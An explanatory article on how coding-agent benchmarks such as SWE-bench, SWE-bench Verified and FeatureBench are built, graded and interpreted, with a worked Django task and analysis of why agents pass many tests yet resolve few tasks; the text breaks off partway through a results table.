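# Benchmarks for software engineering agents: task design, contamination and saturation

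## How agents are tested on resolving a single issue

A benchmark for software engineering agents is a fixed set of programming tasks that are graded automatically. It tests coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they submit a solution. For each task, the agent receives a copy of a real software project and a description of something that needs changing. The people running the benchmark then run tests on the resulting code and count the tasks on which every test passes. AI companies routinely report these counts when they announce a new model.

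*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an agent can resolve a single issue, meaning a written report of a bug or a request for a change, in an existing project. Later benchmarks have generally followed its design, according to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a review of 242 studies of this kind of task.

### Repositories, issues and pull requests

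Programmers keep a project in a repository. GitHub, the website that hosts the projects in SWE-bench, compares a repository to a project folder that also stores the revision history of every file. Each saved change is a commit with its own identifier, so anyone can restore the whole project to its state at a given commit. SWE-bench depends on this because each task starts from the project as it was just before a past fix.

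Anyone can open an issue on a public repository. A person who wants to fix the problem submits a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review and may merge. The edits are written as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove (marked with a minus sign) and the lines to add (marked with a plus sign). A careful contributor also adds tests, which are short programs that run part of the project on a known input and check the result. A test for a calculator might add 2 and 3 and fail unless the answer is 5.

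### The agent and its harness

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that turns this text into actions. It also supplies the tools, prompts, limits and working environment. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) presents a harness for SWE-bench tasks. At each step, the model writes a brief thought and one command. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command.

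The commands cover what a programmer does in an editor. The model can search for a file name or text, open a file in a 100-line window, scroll, and replace a range of lines. If an edit would break the file's syntax, the harness discards it and shows the model the error. The harness also shortens each older output to a single line, which leaves more room for recent material. Yang and colleagues capped spending at $4 a task, and when a run went over, the harness submitted whatever edits existed.

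The loop made a large difference, so a benchmark score always reflects both the model and the harness. The 2023 experiments had no loop. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote a patch in one attempt. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of the tasks that way and 12.47% inside SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues reported a smaller gain in their summary, from 3.8% to 12.47%, but the 3.8% came from a different model, Claude 3 Opus, so the comparison within GPT-4 Turbo better measures what the harness added.

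### From a merged pull request to a task

Jimenez and colleagues noticed that a good pull request can provide the material for a test problem. The issue describes the problem, the contributor's code solves it, and the contributor's tests can check other solutions. They then had to find pull requests in which all three were present and working.

SWE-bench draws on 93,139 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects, including the web framework Django, the algebra system SymPy and the plotting library Matplotlib. The candidates for the benchmark were the 11,407 pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a program looked for phrases such as "fixes #24") and that changed at least one test file.

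Each candidate then went through a trial run. Jimenez and colleagues split the pull request in two. Edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the test patch, and all other edits became the reference patch, the human-written solution on which the task rests. The trial itself had five steps:

1. Restore the repository to the commit just before the pull request.
2. Install the project and add the test patch.
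3. Run the tests in the affected files and record which pass and which fail.
4. Add the reference patch.
5. Run the same tests again and compare the two records.

A test that failed in step 3 and passed in step 5 is a fail-to-pass test, which provides evidence that a patch has fixed the issue. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks that a patch has not broken behaviour that already worked. A candidate was discarded if installation failed or if no test went from failing to passing.

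Jimenez and colleagues also removed candidates whose first test run produced the errors that Python reports when a name does not exist. The tests for such a task could call a new function from the contributor's solution by name, and anyone who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail, however good the solution. After all the filters, 2,294 tasks remained, about one for every forty pull requests.

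The agent receives the old version of the repository and the problem statement, which joins the titles and descriptions of the linked issues. The statement leaves out any discussion from after the contributor's first commit, since it could give the solution away. The harness also withholds the reference patch and the tests from the agent, and the tests are called hidden only for that reason. SWE-bench's public dataset guide lists the issue, the reference patch, the test patch and the names of the grading tests as fields in each task's record, with a note asking people who want to solve the problem not to look at the patch.

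The median task gives the agent an issue of 140 words and a project of almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines to search. The reference patch changes about 15 lines inside one function, and grading uses one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The averages are higher (32.8 changed lines, for instance) because a few tasks are much larger, with the largest patch changing 5,888 lines.

### The grading rule

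To grade a submission, the benchmark software restores the old repository, installs it, adds the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the tests. For task $i$, let $F_i$ be the set of fail-to-pass tests and $P_i$ the set of pass-to-pass tests. Let $s_i(t)$ equal 1 if test $t$ passes on the agent's version of the code, and 0 if it fails or does not appear in the results at all. The result for the task is then

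$$r_i = \prod_{t \in F_i \cup P_i} s_i(t)$$

This product is 1 if every required test passes and 0 if even one does not. A patch that cannot be applied to the code also gets 0, after the software has made one attempt to repair its formatting. For a benchmark of $N$ tasks, the resolved rate is

$$R = \frac{100\%}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, and 286 divided by 2,294 gives the 12.47% above.

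There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks one older behaviour scores 0, the same as an empty patch. In 2023, partial credit would have raised the models' scores only slightly. When Jimenez and colleagues sorted the failed patches by which tests they passed, most had not passed a single fail-to-pass test.

$P_i$ contains only tests from the test files that the original contributor edited, and a large project has many others. An agent could therefore damage a distant part of the project and still have the task counted as resolved. Passing tests also don't show whether the code is readable or easy to maintain. Jimenez and colleagues warned about this from the start, having found that models often wrote less thorough, efficient or readable code than people did.

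### One task worked through: django-11099

Django, the web framework, checks usernames when people register on a website. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported to the Django project that two of these checks accepted names they should have refused. Both checks used the same regular expression, which is a compact pattern describing the strings of characters that a program should accept:

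`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The caret marks the start of the name. The square brackets enclose the permitted characters: `\w`, which stands for letters, digits and the underscore, followed by the four punctuation marks. The plus sign after the brackets means "one or more of these", and the dollar sign marks the end of the name.

The dollar sign causes the problem. According to Python's documentation, it matches at the end of a string and also just before a final newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. A person could therefore register as "joe" followed by a newline, and Django would accept the name as if it were plain "joe".

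Grosse's report also proposed a cure, which was to write `\A` at the start of the pattern and `\Z` at the end. In Python `\Z` matches only at the very end of the string, with no exception for a newline. During the review a developer confirmed that the caret and `\A` behave identically in these two checks, and so put the caret back and kept only the change at the end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the resulting reference patch. It replaces one line in the check for names in plain English letters:

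```diff
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

and makes the identical replacement in the check for names in any alphabet. That is the whole fix, and Django's published source code has both patterns in this form.

An agent starts with the text of Grosse's report and Django's code as it was before the fix. The report names both checks and the module that contains them, so one search is enough to find the file. The agent opens it, changes two lines, perhaps runs a short script to see whether "joe" plus a newline now causes an error, and submits the change.

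The hidden tests are then run on the repaired code. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of Django's test file from a later release, has one test for each of the two checks. Each test passes only if Django accepts every name in a list of good usernames and raises an error for every name in a list of bad ones. Both lists of bad names end with "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. Django accepts that name with the old pattern and rejects it with the new one, so the tests fail before the repair and pass after it. The file also tests the rules for passwords, such as whether Django rejects "godzilla" as too common. A repair to usernames should not change those results, which is the sort of thing a pass-to-pass test checks.

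An agent that copied Grosse's own suggestion, with `\A` as well as `\Z`, would pass these tests, because the tests check what the code does and the two patterns do the same thing. An agent that corrected only the English-letters check would fail the test of the other check and get 0 for the task, despite having made half of the fix. An agent that removed the newline and then accepted the name would also fail, because the tests require an error, and the issue specifies that such names should be rejected.

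### How OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected 500 tasks

Many of the 2,294 tasks were less fair than this. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from the machine learning library scikit-learn. A user had noticed that the library ignored a setting called `copy` and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out and used the pull request discussion, which the agent never sees, to settle the wording of a warning about it. The hidden test accepts a solution only if the code issues that warning word for word, so a competent programmer who made the setting work instead would have failed.

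OpenAI found three kinds of problems in the original set. Some tests were so specific that they rejected correct solutions, and others were unrelated to the issue. Some issue descriptions didn't make clear what the user wanted. On some machines the project did not install properly, so tests failed regardless of what the agent had written. To fix the installation problems, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team rewrote the grading software to run each task in a container, a sealed package holding the project and all the other software it needs. The problems with the tests and descriptions required human judgement.

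OpenAI hired 93 software developers experienced in Python to review a random sample of 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them as an entrance test for the reviewers. Three reviewers then examined each task separately. They scored how clear the issue was and how fair the fail-to-pass tests were from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant a severe fault, and could flag any other major problem. They also estimated how long a developer would need to decide on a solution and write it.

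The most severe of the three scores counted, so one reviewer could have a task removed. Reviewers marked 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions. Many tasks had both problems, and 68.3% were removed in total. About 540 remained. From these, OpenAI chose as many tasks as possible that needed more than an hour, picked the rest at random, and released the resulting 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

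OpenAI conceded that the filter for unfair tasks was probably overzealous, and it removed a larger share of long tasks than of short ones. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks in the original set, or about 377, would take an experienced engineer an hour or more. Only 45 tasks of more than an hour are in the final 500, although OpenAI gave them priority. Roughly one long task in eight therefore survived the review, compared with more than one in three of the short ones. This is unsurprising, because a larger change gives an issue writer more to leave out and a test writer more to be picky about.

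GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on Verified with the best harness OpenAI tried. Part of this increase must come from Verified's larger share of short tasks. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks along with hard ones. The evidence is clearest for tasks of under an hour, which make up most of the data, and weaker for long ones. Later audits found that some tests in Verified's 500 tasks still reject correct solutions.

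### What the 500 tasks exercise

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined the benchmark's 500 tasks for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. All of the tasks are in Python, and nearly half come from Django, one of twelve projects. The five largest projects (Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn) supply over 80% of the tasks, and the five smallest about 8%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Familiarity with Django is a considerable advantage, and most models were probably trained on a good deal of its code because it is public and popular.

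The fixes are small. The table combines the reviewers' time estimates with Brand and Denain's figures for the average size of the reference patches.

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not reported |

The times are estimates by reviewers who did not do the work, and they may be too low. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest category, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the table with. The reviewers were also estimating the time for someone who already knew the code, and it is unclear how well METR's engineers knew it. The order of the categories still seems sound, since the number of changed lines rises with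 the estimated time.

Of the tasks, 87% are bug fixes, 9% ask for a new feature, and 4% are refactorings, in which a programmer reorganises code without changing what it does. Brand and Denain attribute this mix to how the set was built. A pull request that resolves a reported issue and also changes the tests usually fixes one isolated fault. The reviewers then removed vaguely described issues, some of which an engineer could have solved after asking around.

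The main skills that the tasks test are finding a fault in a large, unfamiliar codebase and making a small, correct edit. A 2023 experiment by Jimenez and colleagues, on the original 2,294 tasks, helps to separate the two. Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a keyword search chose the files it saw, 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the reference patch edits, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the edited lines and the 15 lines on either side. Finding the fault clearly mattered, since the score tripled when the model was shown where to edit. But about 94% of the tasks remained unsolved even then, so writing the edit was the greater obstacle for that model.

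In one task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, a model edited the right function but got the change wrong. The issue was that a heading came out badly formatted when the user had switched on a certain option. The model, a smaller one that Jimenez and colleagues had trained, rewrote the function as though the option were always on, so it failed a hidden test that ran the code with the option off. The human contributor's fix checked the option first, as a neighbouring function in the same file already did. Small edits like this still take some understanding of the surrounding code. Agents have become far better at them, and the best score on Verified was 80.9% in February 2026.

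How much diagnosis a task involves depends a good deal on the person who reported the issue. Grosse explained the cause of the username bug and included a working pattern, which left the agent little to figure out. Brand and Denain mention a study in which Aleithan and colleagues call such hints "solution leak" and count them as a defect of the benchmark. Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. They are right that such hints are realistic, but the hints also mean that a resolved task is not always evidence that the agent found the cause by itself.

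The tasks leave out much of a software engineer's work. The agent does not have to find out what a user wants, because reviewers have removed the vague requests, and it would have nobody to ask. It does not choose the structure of a new system or compare designs. All the tasks are in Python, and none use private company code, where a model could not rely on what it had read in training. Reviewers estimated that only three of the 500 tasks would take an engineer more than half a working day. Only about 45 involve adding a new feature.

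## Implementing a whole feature

Implementing a feature makes a program do something new, such as exporting a chart in another file format, whereas fixing a bug makes it do what it was already supposed to do. The programmer has to decide which functions (named pieces of code that other code can run) to write, where to put them and which existing parts of the project should use them. Only about one in ten tasks in SWE-bench Verified requires implementing a feature, so researchers have built benchmarks of only feature tasks.

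### Three meanings of "feature"

For *FEA-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 119 Python projects for pull requests in which new functions and classes made up more than 25% of the edited lines. They then used GPT-4o to read the descriptions and remove pull requests whose main purpose wasn't to add a feature. After a trial run of the tests, 1,401 tasks from 83 of the projects remained. The average reference patch edits 128.5 lines, of which 87.1 belong to the new functions and classes and the other 41 or so fit the new code into the project.

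The SWE-bench team had discarded tasks whose hidden tests call a new function by a name the agent could not guess. Tests of a new feature almost always call such functions, so Li and colleagues kept these tasks and gave the agent each new function's signature, meaning its name and inputs. This makes the grading fairer but fixes part of the design in advance.

FeatBench, a set of 156 tasks, is nearly the opposite. Its pull requests change existing functions without adding or deleting any, according to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026). A pull request might, for example, add a colour option to a function that draws a chart. A language model rewrites the text of the pull request as a feature request, and the agent gets no function signatures.

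Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created each task in *FeatureBench* by deleting a working feature from a finished project and asking the agent to write it again, rather than starting from a pull request. The benchmark has 200 tasks from 24 Python projects, and the task descriptions include signatures.

### A comparison of five benchmarks

Shayanfar and colleagues wanted to choose a benchmark for feature work but could not tell which abilities each one measured. They compared these three with two benchmarks made up mostly of issue fixes: SWE-bench Verified and a 230-task subset of SWE-Gym, a collection built for training agents. They measured the reference patches of all 2,487 tasks on three scales called spread, novelty and centrality.

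Spread describes how a patch is distributed over the project's files and folders. Suppose a patch touches $n$ files and the shares of its changed lines in those files are $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The evenness of the distribution is then

$$E = \frac{s_1 \ln(1/s_1) + \dots + s_n \ln(1/s_n)}{\ln n}$$

A patch with half of its lines in each of two files scores 1. A patch with 90% of its lines in one file and 10% in the other scores 0.47, and a patch to a single file scores 0 by definition. Another measure of spread is the share of the project's folders in which the patch changes files.

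Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the total number of added and deleted lines. It equals 1 for a patch that only adds code and 0.5 for a patch that replaces lines one for one. Centrality combines four measures of the code a patch touches: how many other parts of the project use it, how many parts it uses, how often programmers edited its files in the previous 180 days, and how large and complex the changed functions are.

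Every pair of benchmarks differed clearly on at least two of the three scales. FeatBench was closer in novelty to SWE-Gym than to the other feature benchmarks, as expected, since its tasks never add a function. FeatureBench's novelty values were close to 1 because its reference patches mostly restore deleted code. FEA-Bench had the lowest centrality of the feature benchmarks, plausibly because new code has little history and few other parts of the codebase use it. A company whose agents will mostly adjust existing functions may therefore learn more from FeatBench than from FeatureBench, although both are called feature benchmarks.

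The agents' patches also differed between benchmarks. Between April and June 2026, Shayanfar and colleagues ran three Claude models in Claude Code (Anthropic's own harness) and three Qwen models in Qwen Code on every task, for a total of 14,922 runs. They looked most closely at the 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved. On FeatBench, its patches touched more files, lines and functions than the reference patches. On FeatureBench they touched fewer, and on the other three benchmarks the typical patch was about the size of the reference.

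Signatures may account for part of this, since they narrow the agent's choices and FeatBench supplies none. The comparison cannot confirm this, because nobody ran the same tasks with and without signatures, and the benchmarks differ in many other ways. On FeatureBench, 33.8% of the lines in the reference patches are comments and explanatory text inside functions, which an agent can often omit and still pass the tests, but omitting them would not reduce the number of files or functions. Either the agent found more compact solutions or the tests missed some of what the original code did.

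Agents also differ in how many files they change to complete a task. Among resolved runs, Opus 4.6 changed between 0.8 and 1.25 times as many files as the reference patch 54% of the time, compared with 17% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The Qwen models changed more than twice as many files as the reference in about 60 to 70% of their resolved runs. These figures do not prove that a stronger model writes tidier patches, because each model resolved a different set of tasks and the two model families used different harnesses.

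### How FeatureBench makes a task

Programmers often build a feature over several pull requests, months apart and without a common label. A benchmark that takes one pull request at a time may capture only a piece of it. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by working backwards from a project's tests. A person writes the installation commands for each project, which takes about three minutes, and software does the rest:

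1. **Choose the tests.** Run every test file in the project and keep those that pass. One file normally supplies the fail-to-pass tests. Up to five others supply the pass-to-pass tests.
2. **Trace the function calls.** Run the tests again while a tracing tool records which function calls which.
3. **Build the dependency graph.** Draw each function as a point, with an arrow to every function it called. Mark the functions that ran during the pass-to-pass tests.
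4. **Find the entry points.** Have a language model read the fail-to-pass test file and separate the functions it is meant to test from mere helpers.
5. **Extract the feature's code.** Start at the entry points and follow the arrows. Leave every marked function in place. Delete every unmarked one and continue along its arrows, until none are left or the deleted code reaches a limit of between 3,000 and 5,000 lines.
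6. **Verify the result.** Check that the pass-to-pass tests still pass on the reduced project, that the fail-to-pass tests now fail, and that all of them pass once the deleted code is back.

Let $T$ be the set of entry points and $P$ the set of functions that ran during the pass-to-pass tests. Up to the size limit, the code that step 5 deletes is

$$D = \{\, f : \text{some path of calls leads from } T \text{ to } f \text{ without entering } P \,\}$$

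Zhou and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a test file from Liger-Kernel, a library that speeds up language model training. The file tests a function that measures how much two probability distributions differ, and this function is an entry point. The code also uses a general helper that arranges data in memory, which the language model should leave off its list. If any of the pass-to-pass tests use the helper, it will stay in the project when the feature is removed.

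Step 4 is the least certain. Experts reviewed 605 import statements, the lines that bring outside code into a test file, and judged that 158 of them imported something under test. The language model found 89% of these. Of the items it picked, 81% were correct and the rest were helpers. The pass-to-pass tests catch some of these mistakes, but they come from at most five files, so a function needed only by some other part of the project could be removed without any test failing.

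The pipeline produced 3,825 working environments. For the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues kept the 200 tasks that required more than 100 lines of code and had at least 10 fail-to-pass tests, in test files first added after May 2022. The pipeline also assembled the task descriptions, using a language model to write explanations where the original code had none. To check the descriptions' quality, an engineer with five years of experience revised 30 of them. With the revised descriptions, GPT-5.1-Codex resolved six of the 30 tasks, up from five, and Gemini 3 Pro still resolved three. Badly written descriptions are therefore probably not the main reason for the low scores, though 30 tasks are too few to detect modest faults.

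A "feature" in this benchmark is the code that one test file exercises and the sampled pass-to-pass tests do not. This often matches what a programmer would call a feature. But the agent is restoring code that was once part of the project, so the surrounding code already fits it, whereas a programmer adding a new feature often has to restructure the surrounding code first.

### Extending a repository or starting from scratch

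FeatureBench has two levels. At Level 1, the agent gets the project with the feature missing and has to add it. At Level 2, it gets an empty folder and has to write the same kind of functionality as a separate package, without looking at the original project.

One task, which appears at both levels, asks the agent to implement layer normalisation, a step in a neural network that rescales numbers to keep them in a manageable range. At Level 1, the agent can see how the rest of the Liger-Kernel library implements similar steps. At Level 2, it has only the description and the signature, and it must also write the installation file that lets the hidden tests find its package.

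Zhou and colleagues conclude that starting from scratch is substantially harder, but their results support this only weakly. The published percentages fit a split of 166 tasks at Level 1 and 34 at Level 2, so most Level 1 tasks have no counterpart at Level 2. GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 13.9% of Level 1 tasks and 5.9% of Level 2 tasks, but 5.9% of 34 is two tasks, and matching its Level 1 rate would have taken only about five. Three of the seven agents scored slightly higher at Level 2. A proper test would give agents the same features at both levels.

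### Sizes and scores

Zhou and colleagues compare their Level 1 tasks with the original SWE-bench:

| Average per task | SWE-bench | FeatureBench, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the description | 195 | 4,818 |
| Lines in the reference patch | 32.8 | 790.2 |
| Files in the reference patch | 1.7 | 15.7 |
| Functions in the reference patch | 3 | 29.2 |
| Fail-to-pass tests | 9.1 | 62.7 |
| All tests | 120.8 | 302.0 |

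The gap is even wider for SWE-bench Verified, whose scores people usually quote. Its patches average 14.3 lines by Li and colleagues' count. However, about a third of the lines in FeatureBench's reference patches are comments and explanations, which leaves about 520 lines of working code.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, resolved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified. In Claude Code, it resolved 11.0% of FeatureBench (22 of 200 tasks). The best FeatureBench result in Zhou and colleagues' experiments was 12.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex in the company's own harness, Codex.

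The two benchmarks draw on different projects, which might explain some of the difference in scores. Zhou and colleagues therefore also scored the agents on the eight projects that both benchmarks use. On those, Opus 4.5, running in the open-source harness OpenHands, resolved 5.2% of tasks, and the three other models they tried resolved none. The low scores are clearly not due to unfamiliar projects. But the results by project imply that 5.2% was three tasks out of about 58, so the gap between 5.2% and 11.0% is weak evidence of a real difference.

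The overall score also depends heavily on one project, MLflow, a program for managing machine learning work. MLflow supplies about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks but, by the same arithmetic, 12 of the 22 that Opus 4.5 resolved in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 resolved 10 of the other 151 tasks, or 6.6%.

Scores have risen since. The leaderboard in LiberCoders' *FeatureBench Pipeline* (2026), the page for the benchmark's software, was last updated with new models on 18 May 2026. The new results are for a random sample of 30 tasks. All the agents in this selection ran in OpenHands:

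| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.2% | 46.7% (14 of 30) |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 26.7% (8 of 30) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 20.0% (6 of 30) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 20.0% (6 of 30) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 26.7% (8 of 30) |

The 30 tasks seem easier than the full set, since Opus 4.5 in OpenHands resolved 20% of them and 10.5% of the full set. The jump to 46.7% is still large. In July, *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved between 18 and 28 of the 200 tasks in the full set, depending on the harness.

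Even the May leaderboard predates the strongest models. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that change in stages, was testing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by October. Claude Opus 5 had the best score on SWE-bench Verified as of 1 September, at 97.0%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

### Why agents pass many tests and resolve few tasks

On the full benchmark, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code passed 43% of the fail-to-pass tests in the average task but resolved only 11% of the tasks. The rule that every test must pass becomes much stricter as the number of tests grows. If each of $n$ tests passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them pass is $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$ and the average numbers of fail-to-pass tests,

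$$0.95^{9.1} \approx 0.63 \qquad\qquad 0.95^{62.7} \approx 0.04$$

An agent that passes each test 95% of the time would resolve 63% of tasks with SWE-bench's average number of tests and 4% of tasks with FeatureBench's. It would resolve the median SWE-bench task, which has a single fail-to-pass test, 95% of the time. A gap nearly as wide as the one between 74.4% and 11.0% could therefore arise even if the individual tests for features were no harder to pass.

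Real tests are not independent, however. If they were, and each passed 43% of the time, the chance of passing all 62.7 tests would be less than one in $10^{22}$, and no agent would ever have resolved a task of that size. If the tests in a task always passed or failed together, the resolved rate would also be 43%. The actual resolved rate of 11% lies between the two.

Tests fail together because they depend on the same code. Zhou and colleagues found that the most common error behind Opus 4.5's failures was Python's NameError, which occurs when code uses an undefined name. This can happen when an agent writes a function in one file and uses it in another without importing it. Every test that reaches the undefined name then fails, even if the rest of the code is correct.

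TypeErrors and AttributeErrors were also common. They occur when code passes a function the wrong inputs or tries to use a property or method that an object does not have. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the model guessing how code in another file works instead of opening the file. Most of the remaining failures were AssertionErrors, in which the code ran but gave a wrong answer.

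Wang and colleagues describe a task that required adding tracing to MLflow. Tracing records what a program does as a series of timed steps. An agent that worked from a written plan identified the main parts and implemented many of them. But it left out an import between two files, used the wrong check to decide how to handle a step, and did not finish the code that converts records to another format. It passed 56.7% of the tests. That percentage does not distinguish the missing import, which a programmer might fix in a minute, from the unfinished conversion, which could take much longer.

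Tests in the same task also tend to pass or fail together because some tasks are easier than others. An agent that resolves a few tasks and fails badly at many can have the same average test pass rate as one that passes half the tests in every task. On the May leaderboard, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's test pass rate was about ten percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's, but it resolved two more tasks.

Results for individual projects suggest that tasks with more tests are harder to resolve. The tasks from TRL, a library for training language models, have 352 tests on average. Opus 4.5 in OpenHands passed 97.9% of these tests but resolved none of the tasks. MLflow's tasks are nearly as long as the benchmark's average, at 733 lines, but have only about 26 tests each, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code resolved 24.5% of them. There are exceptions, such as xarray, a library for scientific data. Its tasks have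 fewer tests than MLflow's, but the same agent resolved none of them.

The share of tests passed is also flawed, because some tests may pass before the agent has done anything. One of the pipeline's published configuration files allows up to 30% of the fail-to-pass tests to pass on the reduced project. Six of the seven agents passed exactly 25.0% of the tests for the Python code checker mypy, and six passed exactly 3.8% for the packaging tool hatch. Agents of such different strength are unlikely to get identical scores through their own work. The 43% therefore probably overstates how much of the missing feature Opus 4.5 rebuilt.

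Even by the more generous measure, Opus 4.5 failed more than half of the tests, so the strict rule does not fully explain the low scores. *LoLBench* (2026), which sets long tasks in large software systems, had a similar result with a newer model. Its best agents, built on Claude Opus 5, resolved 14% of the tasks, and the highest share of work completed was 26.3%.

### Are features harder than bug fixes?

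Zhou and colleagues present the fall from 74.4% to 11.0% as evidence that agents are far from able to develop features. The agents failed at most of these tasks, but the tasks differ from bug fixes in size, number of tests and how they were made, and any of these differences could lower the score.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. Every model did worse on the feature requests, by 9 to 17 percentage points when given the original descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, resolved 50.3% of the bug fixes and 33.7% of the feature requests.

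This gap is much smaller than the 63 points between Verified and FeatureBench, but it still overstates the effect of the label. The feature requests needed patches of 187 lines on average, against 82 for the bug fixes. Most of the feature requests must also have come from the harder Pro set, because Verified contains so few. Part of the gap also depends on how people write bug reports. When Kim and colleagues cut the descriptions down to what real users usually provide, scores fell more on the bug fixes than on the feature requests, and the gap shrank to between 4 and 10 points.

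Size has a strong effect within each kind of task. DeepSeek-R1 resolved 18.96% of the FEA-Bench tasks that add one function, 8.24% of those that add two, and 5.47% of those that add three or more. These scores are from early 2025, and the model wrote each patch in one attempt, without an agent loop. The decline shows that larger features are harder than smaller ones. Li and colleagues take it as a sign that features are harder than bug fixes, but the comparison includes no bug fixes.

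Models also score lower on larger changes outside feature benchmarks. In *BC-Bench* (2026), which uses tasks from the business software Business Central, the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by more than 20 percentage points when a task required changes to more than one file, and by more than 25 points when the reference patch was longer than 10 lines.

How spread out a change is may matter more than its length. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 tasks that an agent built on Qwen3-Coder had attempted, usually several times. They trained a statistical model to predict the agent's success from properties of the reference patch, the repository and the task description. Given one solved and one unsolved task, the model rated the solved one as more likely to succeed about 86% of the time. The best predictors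 were the number of separate places the patch edits and the size of the repository.

Shayanfar and colleagues found much the same for all six of their agents. Of the properties they took from the reference patches, how evenly the edits were spread across files had the strongest association with failure. Resolved runs were relatively common for patches that mostly delete code and for patches that mostly add it, while failures were concentrated among patches that do some of each. If writing new code were the main obstacle, failures should have become steadily more common as novelty rose. However, FEA-Bench supplies more than half of the tasks in this analysis, which does not adjust for differences between benchmarks.

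Agents do worse on the features in current benchmarks, probably in large part because the changes are larger, more scattered and subject to more tests. The evidence does not rule out a further difficulty specific to features, such as deciding how new code should fit into an old design. But FEA-Bench and FeatureBench are poorly suited to finding one, because the signatures they provide make many of those decisions for the agent. Scores also changed when Zhou and colleagues varied the signatures, visible tests and step limits, so any comparison has to hold these conditions fixed.

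A size-matched comparison would pair each feature with a bug fix from the same project. The two tasks would have similar numbers of tests, and their reference patches would have similar numbers of lines, files and separate edits. The task descriptions would give equal help, and each agent would attempt every task several times in the same harness. Existing sets barely overlap enough in size for this. FeatureBench excludes tasks of 100 lines or fewer, and the 42 tasks in Verified that reviewers expected to take between one and four hours average 50 lines.

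The missing tasks would not be hard to make, however. With a lower minimum, FeatureBench's software could cut out features of 15 or 50 lines, and the original SWE-bench contains some very large fixes. An easier check would be to take a model like Al-Haque and Johnson's, give it the size and layout of the patch, and see whether adding the label "feature" or "bug fix" improves its predictions.

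## Longer projects, other languages and private code

The benchmarks described so far mostly set one request at a time, in Python, on code that anyone can download. Professional projects may go on for months, use other languages or belong to companies that keep their code private. Researchers have built benchmarks for each of these conditions, but few change only one condition at a time, so a lower score usually has more than one possible cause.

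### Extending a feature in stages

*FeatureArc* comes closest to varying only the length of a project. Each of its 73 tasks follows one feature of a real project through two to ten successive versions, for a total of 263 stages. The agent gets the specifications one at a time and builds on its own code from earlier stages. In one task, it first writes a function that starts a run of an app, then a second that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and later makes the feature accept files. The tasks are in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go.

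The stages come from the project's history. A program traces the commits that built a feature, removes them all to create the starting point, and reapplies them in order to get a reference version for each stage. It selects fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests much as SWE-bench does. These hidden tests run after every stage, and a separate set checks the complete feature at the end.

*FeatureArc* distinguishes four levels of feedback that a user could give between stages: explaining how to fix a failed stage, pointing out what went wrong, revealing only whether the stage passed, or saying nothing. The published experiments cover only the last level, so they do not show how much feedback would help. The agent continues from its own code even after a failed stage.

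The first stage is an ordinary single-request task and therefore serves as a baseline for each agent. The project, harness and four-hour limit per stage stay the same throughout. These are results from October 2026:

| Model | First stage passed | Whole feature passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% |
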